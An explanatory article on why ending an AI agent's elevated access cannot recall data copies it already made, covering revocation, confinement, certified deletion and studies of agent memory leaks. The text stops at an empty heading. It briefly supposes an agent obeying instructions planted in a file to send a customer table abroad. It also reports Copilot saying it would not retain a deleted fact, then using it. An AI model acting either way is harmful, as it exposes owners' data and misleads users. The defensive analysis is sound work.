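# Unrecallable copies of data made during AI privilege elevation

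## What does ending an AI agent's elevated access take back?

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model, usually a large language model, chooses its own steps towards a goal and carries them out through tools such as a file reader, a database client or a command line. Organisations normally limit what an agent can reach, but sometimes they widen the limits for a short while, for instance so that the agent can search a network for an intruder. This temporary grant of wider access is called privilege elevation. Ending it stops the agent from retrieving more protected material from the organisation's systems, but does not take back what the agent has already retrieved or remove copies it has placed elsewhere.

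A permission is a rule that allows a particular user or program to do a particular thing to a particular resource. The National Academies' *Appendix F Glossary* defines access similarly, as a subject's right to use an object, such as by reading a file or running a program. A credential is a password, key or token that proves the right to use a system. The agent holds the credential, but the permission is an entry in the owner's records, which the owner can delete at any time. Revocation means withdrawing a permission so that the system refuses later requests under it. The scope of a grant is the set of resources and actions it covers, and revocation withdraws access to that same set.

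Elevation has two common forms. With just-in-time access, the owner grants access for one task and sets it to expire when the task or a time limit ends. Microsoft, which sells a service for managing such grants, notes that temporary rights allow the same actions as permanent ones, but are for people who don't need them all the time. Break-glass access is for emergencies. It bypasses the usual approval, and someone reviews it afterwards.

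### Why defenders widen an agent's access

Network defence is the main case because it is urgent and can require looking almost anywhere. In IT-Online's *Security teams can give AI more room to act if limits are built in* (2026), Sasha Slankamenac, an architect at the consultancy Dariel, estimates that an analyst can spend most of an hour gathering information before making any judgement. An agent can do much of that gathering, and it can cut a single laptop off from the network within seconds when the evidence is clear. This is a practitioner's estimate, not a measurement, but defenders have reason to hurry. ITmedia's *「ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説」崩壊 AIエージェント時代に企業が迫られる“防御の再設計”*, a Japanese trade report, describes an intrusion investigated by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, in which the attackers' AI agents did about two weeks of work in less than ten hours.

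The need to look anywhere is harder to reconcile with least privilege, the standard advice since the 1970s that each user or program should get only the permissions its work requires. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that companies used to set permissions by job role because nobody could redo them for each task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the permissions when the task is assigned and avoid issuing unneeded credentials that could be misused. That works well when the task names its resources, but "find the intruder" names none, and a person who entered through one laptop may have moved to any machine. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how anyone can establish least privilege for an agent whose necessary actions are unpredictable in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity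 and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards institute NIST. They also list security agents as a use case with elevated risk, because security data is itself sensitive.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes a compromise in which an agent starts with little authority and may acquire more within limits set by the owner. The agent can see the drawbacks of each extra permission, so it can prefer routes with fewer drawbacks and give back authority it no longer needs. The limits would still have to be wide for an intruder hunt.

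*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, advises organisations never to give agents broad access to sensitive data and to use them only for low-risk tasks. Two months later, the directorate (2026) described agents as a potential force multiplier for defenders, but still recommended that organisations begin with low-risk uses and widen privileges gradually. An organisation following this advice would let an agent open its most valuable files only at the last stage, if at all.

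### A four-hour grant, step by step

In an invented example, monitoring software at a company that trains AI models reports a stranger's login on an internal server. The company's defensive agent can normally read alerts and network logs. To find the intruder, it must also open files on every server the intruder may have reached, and to shut the intruder out, it must change firewall rules and user accounts. The company elevates the agent's access from 12:00 to 16:00. Four hours is an ordinary length, as Microsoft lets administrators set the maximum for a temporary role between one and 24 hours.

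Three items on those servers matter most:

- a 32-byte signing key, a secret number with which the company signs its software updates so that customers' computers accept them as genuine;
- a 2 GB table of customer records;
- 1 TB of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Whoever holds them and enough hardware can run the model.

The grant begins with a request that states which servers the agent wants to reach, what it wants to do there, for how long and why. A person then approves or refuses the request, either directly or through a policy written beforehand. Microsoft gives its customers' approvers 24 hours to respond, after which the user must resubmit an unanswered request. That is far too slow for the intrusion Unit 42 described, so the company needs either an approver on call or a break-glass procedure. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper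 for the OpenID Foundation, also warns that users who face thousands of requests may begin to approve them by reflex.

After approval, the company's authorisation server issues a credential, in this case a token, which is a string of characters that the agent attaches to each request and that stops working at 16:00. The agent needs some credential in order to ask for this one, a problem that *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls the bootstrap paradox. The solution is to give the agent an everyday identity that proves only which program is asking, and to issue the authority for an action separately, after checking the user, the policy and the particular call. A thief who steals the everyday identity can then ask for the customer table but has no right to it yet. Short lifetimes matter more for agents than for staff, who can confirm a login with a second factor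 such as a code on a phone. Agents have no equivalent, according to GovTech Review's *Updating the Essential Eight for the age of artificial intelligence*, which recommends tokens that expire soon and work only for specific resources.

The owner can narrow the grant further. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends permissions that specify the operation as well as the dataset, such as read-only access to certain rows. In the example, the owner might let the agent read the customer table's change history but not the customers' addresses. The agent cannot copy data it could never read, so narrowing what it can read has a lasting effect.

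Between 12:00 and 16:00, each of the agent's requests goes to a reference monitor, which checks requests for protected resources against the current permissions. This works only if nothing can bypass or tamper with the monitor, and if it checks every request. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners explain that if software checks an agent's rights only at start-up, an attacker can exploit an old "allow" decision.

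The token expires at 16:00. If the agent had found the intruder at 14:30, the company could have revoked the grant then. In either case, the reference monitor checks the agent's next request for the customer table, finds no current permission, and denies it.

In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) built Portico, a reference monitor for coding agents, and traced a much smaller grant of this kind. The agent had to carry a timeout setting from one source file into another. It started with access to the first file and its tests, and requested the second file when it reached that step. Portico then issued handles, which are references that work only for a particular file, action and grant. Once the tests passed, Portico withdrew the handles, and it refused access when the agent tried an old one.

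Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a system that made the same grants at the same moments but never revoked them. Both completed the tasks equally well. Portico rejected all ten attempts to reuse access after the grant had closed, and the other system allowed all ten. The test was small and used controlled tasks, but it is still good evidence that revocation can block further access, at least where the owner routes every tool call through the monitor. Studies of ordinary deployments, where revocation is often incomplete, are less reassuring.

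Santos-Grueiro notes that when several requests run at once, even a sound monitor has to check again immediately before each action takes effect. Otherwise, revocation stops new decisions, but actions the monitor has already permitted continue. A transfer of the model weights that began at 15:50 might then finish well after the grant had ended.

### What is different at 16:01

Suppose that the company's revocation works perfectly. The agent can no longer read any of the three items, and it can no longer write to the firewall rules or the user accounts. If it made copies outside the servers before 16:00, these are the consequences:

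| Item | What the agent can no longer do | What an earlier copy still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Signing key, 32 bytes | Read the key | Signing software as the company, until the company replaces the key |
| Customer table, 2 GB | Read the table, including records added later | Reading every record as it stood at the time of copying |
| Model weights, 1 TB | Read the weights, including later versions | Running the model on any sufficient hardware |

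Revoking access is still useful after the agent has made a copy that cannot be recalled. It stops the agent from getting data created later, such as new customers' records or next month's model, and from going back for anything it did not copy.

The agent's changes also outlast its elevated access. A firewall rule it added at 13:00 is still in force at 16:01, and any account it created is still active. But these changes are in systems the company controls, so an administrator who finds them can reverse them. The company has no such control over a copy on somebody else's machine.

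This creates a problem for the popular rule that an agent may act freely when its actions are easy to undo. Slankamenac, in IT-Online, suggests that agents may take actions with little or no approval when the effects are limited and easy to undo, such as isolating one machine or gathering evidence. Guidance for defenders from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) similarly calls for human approval of "high impact or state-changing actions" and would confine autonomous action to what is reversible. Reading a file changes nothing on the server, so it is safe for keeping the network running, but it can compromise secrecy permanently. A company can restore a firewall rule from a backup, but it cannot make a key secret again after someone has copied it. A rule based on reversibility would therefore need to count reading secrets as an irreversible action. The Australian Signals Directorate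 separately advises organisations to restrict the data they expose to AI systems, which covers part of the gap.

### Copies inside and outside the scope

An out-of-scope copy is one stored where revoking the original permission does not affect it. The permissions that govern the copy's location matter much more than its distance from the original. If the agent copies the customer table into a temporary folder on a server covered by the grant, it loses access to the folder when the grant ends at 16:00, so this copy is within scope. If it attaches the same table to a ticket in the company's help-desk system, which it uses every day, it can still open the attachment at 16:01, so that copy is out of scope even though the data never left the company. The same test applies to a derived copy, which is a summary, excerpt or other product from which someone can recover the protected information.

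An agent may make such a copy on purpose. This can be theft, as when the agent obeys instructions that an attacker planted in a file and sends the table to a server abroad. The agent could also save the table to separate storage in case the intruder deletes the evidence, as a conscientious investigator might.

Other copies are by-products of ordinary work. To examine a file, the agent has to load its contents into the context window, the text from which the model works. Ending the agent's elevated access does not clear that text, and revocation in Santos-Grueiro's design also leaves the earlier conversation intact. The agent may then quote a few customer records in its report, since Slankamenac describes a useful agent as one that gives the analyst a summary with the evidence attached. Tools also make copies. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners distinguish a compromised agent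 that uses a tool to smuggle data out from a malfunctioning tool that leaks it by accident, and caution that the accidental leak may go unnoticed.

Size affects how data is likely to be copied. The signing key, written as 64 hexadecimal characters, fits on one line of a log, and an agent could record it there without intending to keep it. The customer table is more likely to leak by accident a few rows at a time. A terabyte of weights will not fit into a report or a context window, so a complete copy requires a file transfer command or a backup job that happens to run during the four hours.

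## Why can a permission be revoked but a copy not recalled?

A permission takes effect only when the reference monitor checks it. Every read by the agent requires a new check, so the owner can block later reads at any time by changing the rule.

When the monitor approves a read, the server sends the agent a copy of the file's contents. If the agent saves that copy on another machine, anyone who opens it there is subject only to that machine's rules, if it has any. The company can delete its own rule about the original, but this has no effect on the other machine, because no program there checks that rule.

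The signing key is the simplest case. It is 32 bytes long, so it is a whole number below 2^256. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, a paper on access control, describe access to data as "knowledge limited rather than permission limited". A program that can work out an integer can have it, even if that integer is somebody's private key. The company can only protect the file that contains the key, because it cannot forbid a program to contain a particular number. Protecting the file is normally enough, since nobody could guess one number out of roughly 10^77, but an agent that has read the file does not need to guess.

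### Cutting off access with a forwarder

Miller and Shapiro were writing about capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both identifies an object and carries the right to use it. Because a capability gives full and permanent access, several researchers had concluded that systems built on capabilities could not support revocation. Miller and Shapiro reply that Redell had solved the problem in 1974 with a forwarding program, which they call a caretaker. In their example, Alice, Bob and Carol are all programs, and Alice wants to give Bob access to Carol that she can later withdraw:

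1. Alice creates a caretaker and a revoker, which share a variable called "target". At first, the target is Carol.
2. Alice gives Bob a reference to the caretaker instead of a reference to Carol.
3. Whenever Bob sends the caretaker a message, it passes the message on to the current target.
4. To end Bob's access, Alice calls the revoker, which sets the target to nothing. Bob still has his reference to the caretaker, but his messages no longer reach Carol.

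The handles in Santos-Grueiro's Portico serve a similar purpose, since the agent keeps a reference that stops working when the grant closes.

Suppose Carol is the customer table and Bob is the defensive agent. At 13:00 the agent asks for row 17, the caretaker forwards the request, and the agent receives the row. At 16:00 the company calls the revoker, and a request for row 18 fails. But row 17 is already in the agent's memory. In the model, a reply is a message like any other, and the revoker changes only where future messages go, so it can't retrieve one that has already arrived.

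Miller and Shapiro add in a footnote that their simple caretaker works only if Carol does not give her clients direct access to herself. A firewall meets this condition. The agent can send it commands through the caretaker but never gets direct access to it, so revocation prevents the agent from sending it any more commands. A file of secrets cannot meet the condition if the agent has to read it, because reading the file gives the agent its contents.

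Miller and Shapiro also distinguish permission from authority. Permission covers what a program may do to an object directly, while authority includes what it can do through other programs. If Alice may read a password file and sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has the authority to read the file but not the permission, so a list of permissions would omit him. They similarly criticize an earlier proposal by Karger and Herbert to give security officers a list of everyone with access to a compromised object, because the list would omit anyone who reached the object through a caretaker.

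The same gap matters more when copies exist. An engineer can study what a caretaker does because it is a program in the company's own system, but a copy on an outside machine does not appear in the company's arrangement of permissions. At 16:01 the access list for the customer table can correctly show that the agent has no right to read it, even though the agent or a third party has a full copy.

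### Revocation along a chain of grants

In practice, one grant often leads to others. The defensive agent might start a helper agent for each server and pass on part of its access, so the company has to decide what happens to the helpers when it revokes the first grant. Hagström and others (2001) classified the possible answers, drawing on how database systems handled them. Cramer and Casini, in *Postulates for Revocation Schemes*, explain the classification, which has three dimensions:

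- **Propagation** is about the people or programs further down the chain. A local revocation affects only the agent, and a global one also affects the helpers to which it gave access. Cramer and Casini suggest keeping the later grants when an employee simply changes jobs, but deleting them when the employee has abused the access.
- **Dominance** matters when the agent has the same right from a second administrator. A weak revocation leaves the second grant alone. A strong one removes it too, provided that the second administrator's own power to revoke depends on the person revoking.
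- **Resilience** concerns later grants. If the company merely deletes the permission, another administrator can grant it again the next day. If it issues a negative authorisation, which is a standing ban, the ban overrules new grants until somebody lifts it.

With two choices in each dimension, there are eight kinds of revocation. A company that suspects its agent of theft would probably want the strong, global and resilient kind.

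Revoking permissions correctly is difficult even when nothing has been copied. In one of Cramer and Casini's examples, user A has authorised both B and C. B is about to give C the same access again, just as A is about to carry out a strong, global deletion of B's rights. C keeps access if A acts first but loses it if B does, even though A authorised C directly and had no complaint about C. Cramer and Casini propose formal requirements that would prevent the result from depending on who acts first.

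These are all questions about rights. In Cramer and Casini's mathematical version, a revocation framework is a function *F* that takes an ordered list of grants and revocations, *Π*, and returns *F(Π)*, the set of users and programs with access. The list does not record reads. Two afternoons could have the same grants and revocations in the same order, even if a helper agent copies all 2 GB of the customer table on the first and opens nothing on the second. *F(Π)* would be identical for both. An administrator can use the framework to determine correctly who may make requests from now on, but even the most thorough of the eight revocations does nothing about data that has already been read.

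### Confining a program that has to read secrets

If a company cannot get a copy back, it has to stop the agent from sending one out. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) named this task. It considers a customer who gives confidential data to a service, a program that somebody else owns. The confinement problem is how to prevent the service from passing the data to the program's owner. Access rules alone cannot solve it, because the service needs to read the data to do its job.

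Lampson contrasts a leak with a service that does its work badly. Bad work gives the customer incorrect results, which are evidence for a claim against the service's owner, whereas a leak generally leaves no sign that anything has happened. The defensive agent could harm the company in both ways. A bad firewall rule would break someone's connection and lead to complaints, but if the agent copied the signing key, the original would keep working as before.

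Miller and Shapiro show how to solve part of the problem with the analogy of a pocket calculator. A buyer who does not trust the manufacturer can still type in private figures, because no wires come out of the calculator. In the software equivalent, the manufacturer supplies only code, and the customer starts the program and decides which connections it gets. The program then cannot contact the manufacturer unless the customer gives it a connection for doing so.

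Miller and Shapiro's method does not cover covert channels, which are ways of signalling through something not meant for communication, such as the timing of a program's actions. It also does not apply to a program that is already running elsewhere. Their example is a calculation service on the manufacturer's website, whose existing connections the customer cannot see. This is a serious limit for AI agents, since many companies use a model by sending text to its developer's servers. Such a company can confine the agent's tools on its own network, but it cannot confine the model itself.

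A company also has to confine the agent before the agent can access the data. Isolating it at 16:00 prevents it from sending anything out after that, but cannot undo a transfer made at 14:00.

### Undoing a write and undoing a disclosure

Some security designs deliberately allow risky actions and repair the damage afterwards. Povey (1999), in *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix*, calls this optimistic access control, which is close to the idea behind break-glass access. He observes that designers consider the risk of granting access but rarely the risk of refusing it. In his example, someone with an urgent deadline comes to work early and finds that the printer's configuration has changed. No administrator is there, and ordinary users cannot edit the configuration file. An optimistic system would allow the edit and log it, and an administrator would decide later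 whether it was reasonable. The system would forbid only actions classed as dangerous.

The approach depends on recovery. Povey built a program for the Solaris operating system called tudo, for "Trusted User Do". Before a user modifies a file, tudo backs it up in a protected area. When the session ends, it works out what changed and records enough to reverse the change. It can delete a file the user created, or restore a file's old name or permissions. Rollback works in these cases because the administrator controls the place where the damage occurred and still has the earlier version.

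A disclosure leaves the original file unchanged, so there is nothing in it to roll back. The disclosure changes the contents of some other memory, and to reverse that, the owner would have to find that memory and be able to erase it. *Crypto for optimistic transactions ?* (Mitchell, 2018), a post to a cryptography mailing list, quotes Henry Baker's point about transactions in general that there is no "undo" for learning a bit of information. Mitchell answers that hardware can wipe the registers where a processor temporarily keeps such information. That is true, but it helps only while the information is still inside hardware that the owner controls.

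One of Povey's formal rules requires each permitted operation to have a compensating operation that returns any modified data to a valid state. Reading the signing key modifies nothing, so it satisfies the rule. An administrator who applied the rule literally would class theft of the key as fully recoverable.

This is more a consequence of what Povey set out to protect than a mistake. He builds on a model by Clark and Wilson, who argued that commercial systems mainly need to preserve data integrity, whereas military systems aim to prevent disclosure. His program can deny or log a read, but its recovery feature deals with modifications to files. He comes closest to discussing disclosure when he describes a user who loosens the permissions on an important file, such as the password file. Tudo can restore the permissions, he writes, but the administrator "can never be sure what the user did"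 in the meantime. He also leaves reversing network communications to future work, because it is unclear what a compensating action would be. Such communications would include an outgoing message that contains a key.

Povey suggests that optimistic control might suit urgent, collaborative work such as health care. It would work when a doctor enters the wrong dose in a patient's record, since someone can correct the entry. It would do much less about an employee who looks up a neighbour's diagnosis, but logging is still worthwhile. If every read passed through the monitor, the log shows which files the employee or agent opened, which narrows down what they could have copied.

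### Why a holder cannot prove deletion

The owner could ask whoever has the copy to delete it, but with ordinary data, no test can prove that they have done so, however clever the test is.

Suppose the company learns that a contractor has the customer table on a disk, disk A. The company may ask any questions it likes and set any tasks, and at the end it either accepts that the contractor has deleted the table or does not. Compare an honest contractor with one who first saves a second copy on disk B:

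| Stage | Honest contractor | Cheating contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | Has the table on disk A | Copies the table from disk A to disk B |
| The company asks for a calculation on the table, to confirm which data is there | Returns the correct result | Returns the same result |
| The company tells the contractor to overwrite disk A with random data and send the data back | Does so | Does so |
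| After the test | Has no copy | Has the copy on disk B |

The cheating contractor carries out every instruction on disk A exactly as the honest one would, so the company receives the same messages from both and accepts both with the same probability. Stricter questions do not help, because they change both probabilities equally.

Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, contrast an encrypted file with a locked safe. If Alice lends Bob a safe without the key and he returns it intact, the return proves that he can no longer read what is inside. If she sends him an encrypted file, he can send it back and keep an identical one. As *Composably secure device-independent encryption with certified deletion* (2020) explains, a deletion certificate from Bob could convince Alice only that he had deleted one copy. Encryption does not solve this, since Bob can save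 the encrypted file and, as *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion, Revisited* (2021) points out, decrypt it at any later time if he has the key.

The argument depends on Bob, the holder, being able to copy the data without damaging it and store the copy where Alice cannot check. Researchers have found ways to prove a form of deletion by removing one of these abilities.

### Filling a device's whole memory

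*Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) describes a method that leaves no place to hide data on a small device, such as a wireless sensor. The device may contain malicious software that an operator wants to remove remotely. It has a fixed amount of memory, and the operator knows how much.

If the writable memory holds *n* bits, the operator sends the device *n* random bits, and the device must store them all and send them back. Random bits cannot be compressed, so storing them leaves no room for anything else. A device that secretly keeps *b* bits of old data has to discard *b* of the random ones, and its chance of guessing them all correctly is 1 in 2^*b*. To hide a 32-byte key, it would have to guess 256 bits.

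Sending everything back is slow, so Perito and Tsudik also designed a version in which the device returns a short checksum. The last random bits to arrive serve as the checksum's secret key, so the device cannot begin the calculation until it has received everything. With an ordinary checksum, the device could do the calculation as the bits arrived and never store them. On a MicaZ sensor with 644 KB of memory, sending the random data took about 59 seconds, and calculating the checksum took another 28 to 95 seconds, depending on the method.

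They suggest saving more time by checking only some of the memory. In their example, the operator checks 512 of 5,120 blocks, each 128 bytes long, and has a better than 99% chance of detecting unwanted software that occupies 51 blocks. But a signing key fits in a single block, so the same check would miss it nine times out of ten, which makes the shortcut nearly useless for proving that a small secret is gone.

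The full method requires that nobody has altered the device's hardware and that the device communicates only with the operator during the test. Bursuc, Gil-Pons and colleagues explain in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* that a device could otherwise easily defeat the test by having another computer produce the answers. They replace the ban on communication with a time limit. The operator asks for randomly chosen parts of the stored data and measures how quickly each answer arrives. If the other computer is far enough away, the device cannot consult it in time and has to answer from its own memory.

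For the contractor's server, the main obstacle is that the company does not know how many disks the contractor has. The amount of data matters less, because a link that carries 10 gigabits a second could fill a one-terabyte disk in about 13 minutes. Even on a sensor, the test proves only that this device no longer has the data. If the device sent a copy elsewhere the day before, it can still pass the test.

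### Data that cannot be copied

Broadbent and Islam remove the other assumption, that the holder can copy the data, by using quantum states, which in general cannot be copied. Alice encodes a message partly in qubits, the quantum equivalent of bits, and sends them to Bob. She prepares each qubit in one of two ways, called bases. Measuring a qubit in the basis Alice used reveals its bit, while measuring it in the other gives a random result and destroys the bit. Bob does not know which basis she used for each qubit.

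In simplified form, the scheme works like this:

1. Alice chooses a random bit for each qubit. She encodes some of them in the first basis and the rest in the second.
2. She uses the first-basis bits to calculate a mask that hides her message. The second-basis bits are for checking.
3. To delete the message, Bob measures every qubit in the second basis and sends Alice the results. This destroys the bits he would have needed for the mask.
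4. Alice compares his results with her second-basis bits. If they match, she accepts the deletion.

Bob might try to cheat by measuring some qubits in the first basis to learn the mask, but he cannot tell which ones are for checking. Each time he measures a checking qubit in the wrong basis, he has to guess the result Alice expects, and he is right half the time. With 20 such qubits, he would guess all of them correctly about once in a million attempts.

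Broadbent and Islam prove security against more general attacks with an uncertainty relation:

*H*min(*X* | *E*) + *H*max(*Z* | *Z′*) ≥ *n*

Here *n* is the number of qubits. The first term measures how hard it is to guess the first-basis results, *X*, from everything a cheat has kept, *E*. The second measures how uncertain the second-basis results, *Z*, remain given the results Bob reported, *Z′*. The full version also allows for a small probability of failure. If Bob's report is accurate, the second term is small, so the first must be large. A better proof of deletion therefore means that Bob can know less about the message.

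The proof assumes that Bob gets the decryption key only after he has sent his results. If he had the key earlier, he could read the message without disturbing the qubits and still produce a convincing proof of deletion. The defensive agent can't meet this condition because it has to read files to find the intruder, and once it has read a file, it can copy the contents as ordinary data. Quantum deletion could at most help with material that the agent stores or carries but cannot open, such as an encrypted backup.

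Later work has extended provable deletion to more encryption methods without removing this difficulty. *Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2022) gives a general way to add it to many of them. *Enhanced Security of Public Key Encryption with Certified Deletion* (2025) notes that in the public-key version, a dishonest receiver can extract the secret and still produce a valid certificate, and concludes that a perfect version that prevents this is impossible.

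### But people delete copies every day

A company can delete copies from servers it runs and confirm that they are gone. If the agent attached the customer table to a help-desk ticket, an administrator can remove the attachment, erase it from the backups and check the result. The company doesn't need proof from the help-desk server because it can examine the disks itself. Bursuc and colleagues make a similar distinction between erasure tools, which make sensitive data unrecoverable even by forensic methods, and proofs of erasure, which give a verifier evidence about a device that may be compromised.

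Copies that other people hold often disappear too. A contractor asked to delete data may well comply, and a contract with penalties makes this more likely. The company can reasonably believe the contractor's confirmation, but only because of what it knows about the contractor, since a dishonest one could send the same confirmation. Broadbent and Islam mention the European Union's "right to be forgotten" as a possible use for their scheme. That right entitles people to have an organisation erase their data when it no longer needs to be kept, but with ordinary data they cannot verify that no copy remains.

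Unknown copies are worse, because no one can request the deletion of a copy without knowing where it is. An investigator who finds and deletes three copies of the table has made it harder to steal, but has not established that there were only three. The company could make a stolen signing key useless by replacing it, but it cannot replace its customers' names and addresses, so protecting that table depends largely on whether the company can work out where the agent's copies went.

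## Where do copies made by an AI agent end up?

The software around the model makes most of an agent's copies, because it passes text between programs and saves some of it at each step. The easiest way to find these copies is to follow one record. Row 17 of the customer table, which the defensive agent read at 13:00, contains a customer's name, home address and phone number. Suppose the intruder had changed the phone number, so the agent has a good reason to mention the row in its work.

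### One record on its way through the agent's work

The database client returns the row as text, called tool output. The agent program adds this text to the context window and sends the whole window to the model. If the model runs on its developer's servers, this sends the row outside the company before the agent has decided what to do with it. The model keeps nothing between requests, so the program sends the row again at each later step. The developer may log those requests for as long as its contract with the company allows. Its servers also store the model's earlier calculations on the text in a KV cache, to avoid repeating them. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (Yao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists the KV cache among the places where information survives inside a running agent.

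The company usually keeps a transcript too, with every request, tool output and reply. It needs one to review a break-glass grant afterwards, but a transcript detailed enough to show what data the agent read also contains a copy of that data. A log of file names and row numbers would be safer to keep, though less useful to the reviewer.

After an hour or two the context window fills up. The program then has the model replace the older text with a summary, which will probably include the phone number because it matters to the case. The agent might also ask a helper agent to search for logins connected with that number, which puts the number into the helper's context window and transcript. Or the agent might check the number with an outside fraud-detection service, which receives it as a query.

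An outside service can learn something about a record even if the agent never sends it. Lin, Wang and Zhang's *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that remembers a user's medical restriction. The booking service sees only the appointment time the assistant chose, but the restriction influenced that choice.

At the end of the investigation, the agent may save what it learned to long-term memory, which it can search in later sessions. The memory software computes an embedding of each note, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning and is used to find similar texts. The nightly backup then copies the memory, the transcript and the help-desk tickets.

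| Where the data is | Who controls that place | Effect of ending the elevated access |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary file on a server covered by the grant | The company | The agent can no longer open the file |
| Tool output and context window | The company, and the model's developer if it hosts the model | None; the text stays until the program clears it |
| Transcript | The company | None |
| Log of requests to the model | The model's developer | None |
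| KV cache | Whoever runs the model | None; the data stays until the server discards it |
| Summary of earlier work | The company | None; the agent goes on working from it |
| Long-term memory and embeddings | The company or its memory supplier | None; later sessions can retrieve them |
| Message to a helper agent | Whoever runs the helper | None, even if the helper also loses access to the table |
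| Backup | The company or its storage supplier | None; the copy stays until the backup expires |
| Query to an outside service | The service's operator | None; the company can only ask for deletion |

Revocation affects only the temporary file. The company has to find and delete the other copies on its own systems separately, and it relies on the model's developer or the fraud-detection service to do the same for the copies they hold.

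The agent's temporary token may also end up in the transcript if the program logs whole requests. That copy is useless after 16:00, but other stored credentials may last longer. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what agents retain between tasks, warns that a cached credential can grant access long after the user meant it to lapse.

A designer can have the system discard some of these copies when the session ends. *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) describes an agent memory that drops temporary files, tool logs, the model's reasoning and any changes the user has not accepted. It also replaces the raw data with a compact description of how the data is organised. The aim is to improve the agent's work rather than to keep data secret, since an old tool log can lead the agent to repeat an earlier solution. The design is poorly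 suited to investigating an intrusion, where the tool log is evidence.

### How agent memory makes derived copies

Long-term memory can carry data from an elevated session into ordinary ones. At 16:01 the agent is no longer allowed to read row 17. But if a colleague asks it about the intrusion a month later, the memory software can find the note with the phone number and put it back into the context window. The reference monitor for the customer table does not block this, because the agent never requests access to the table.

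Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, explain how such notes multiply in mem0, an open-source memory system for agents:

1. When new messages arrive, mem0 searches for older memories on similar subjects.
2. It shows the messages and the older memories to a language model, which writes new memories, such as single facts or a summary of the day.
3. It computes an embedding of each new memory and stores it for searching.
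4. Later searches bring these memories back, and the model uses them to write more.

A phone number can therefore pass from a message into a summary, and from the summary into a profile written a week later. To see how often this happens, Ameur and colleagues had a small open model build such a memory from 128 sessions of long two-person conversations. The model wrote 967 derived memories from 2,795 conversation turns, about one for every three turns.

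The conversations contained 35 planted secrets, such as the code to an apartment door. The model copied 14 of them exactly into its derived memories. In a longer run, a larger model copied 60 of 71 secrets exactly. Both models were small by current standards, the larger with 7 billion parameters, and frontier models may copy more or fewer, according to the paper.

Deleting a memory can create another copy. Ameur and colleagues read the code of mem0 version 2.2.1 and found that its delete operation writes the old text of the memory into a history table. They then gave mem0 six messages, two of which contained a total of three secrets, and it wrote 11 memories. They searched for the secrets and deleted the three memories that matched. No remaining memory mentioned a secret, but all three secrets were still in the files on disk.

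Ordinary databases cause a similar problem, because deleting a row often just marks its space as free. In the test with 35 secrets, an attacker who had all the files could recover all 35 secrets after a normal deletion. The search index also kept embeddings that it had only marked as deleted. From these, the attacker could pick the true sentence out of 100 similar ones for 26 of the secrets. Assuming that the attacker has stolen the storage is a strong assumption, but it is reasonable for a backup that a supplier holds.

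Marking a record as revoked can be even weaker. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) examines how memory systems handle withdrawn company rules. By default, the system Graphiti gives the old rule an end date but still returns it in searches. The study concerns outdated rules rather than secret data, but under the same default, a customer's address could still appear in searches after being marked as revoked.

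### Asking an agent about something its owner deleted

Most people will never see an agent's memory files, but they can ask the agent questions. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi et al., 2026) tested whether an agent would reveal a secret after its owner had deleted the original record. The study used 200 invented profiles, each with a secret code, and ran each profile twice on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

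In one run, the agent's memory received a record containing a secret code. The software summarized the memory, then deleted the record but kept the summary. The other run was identical except that a harmless record replaced the one with the code. If an agent produced the code only in the first run, the agent could not have guessed it or known it from training.

A single direct question recovered the exact secret from 136 of the 200 exposed agents and from none of the others, a difference of 0.680 in recovery rate. A script that could ask up to ten questions raised the difference to 0.735, but nearly all successful recoveries in the study came on the first question.

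These figures measure how readily a model reveals a secret that is still in its memory, not how often deletion leaves a copy behind. The summary joined the original records word for word, so it contained everything in them, and the benchmark gave the model all the remaining memory. When the memory had no summaries, deleting the record left nothing to recover.

Saleh and colleagues then removed every summary that drew on the deleted record and rebuilt it from the remaining records. After this, they observed no recovery. The clean-up was possible because the software had a complete list of each summary's sources. Saleh and colleagues describe the result as an idealised upper bound, and a company with gaps in its list would probably do worse.

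In a further test, the memory held the three parts of a code in separate notes, along with the rule for joining them, but never the whole code. Three models still put the code together in 62 to 99% of cases. A search of these memories for the complete code would have found nothing.

A scoring program can also miss a leak because of where the secret appears in the reply. One model's replies contained the secret in 77 of 104 cases but scored zero, because the model had put the secret in a field that the program did not read. A company that tests its own agent should therefore read the replies as well as the score.

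An agent that is still working poses a harder problem, because it has already used the information. Yao and colleagues deleted a record from an agent's memory mid-session and found that the agent leaked the contents as often as it did without the deletion. Telling the agent to forget seemed to work when they asked one ordinary question, but the agent revealed the secret every time they asked a set of six questions designed to draw it out. They also removed the exact words from the source, but the model had already paraphrased them in its summary. The agent still acted on a withdrawn preference in 80% of episodes, without ever repeating the exact words.

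Deleting a fact from an AI assistant's saved memories can leave a copy in its chat history. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, Ohrimenko (2026) removed a fact from the "Saved memories" of Microsoft's Copilot and asked it to forget the fact. Copilot replied that it would not retain the fact, but referred to it in a later answer because it was still in the chat history. This single demonstration does not show how often the problem occurs.

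### When the remaining notes imply the secret

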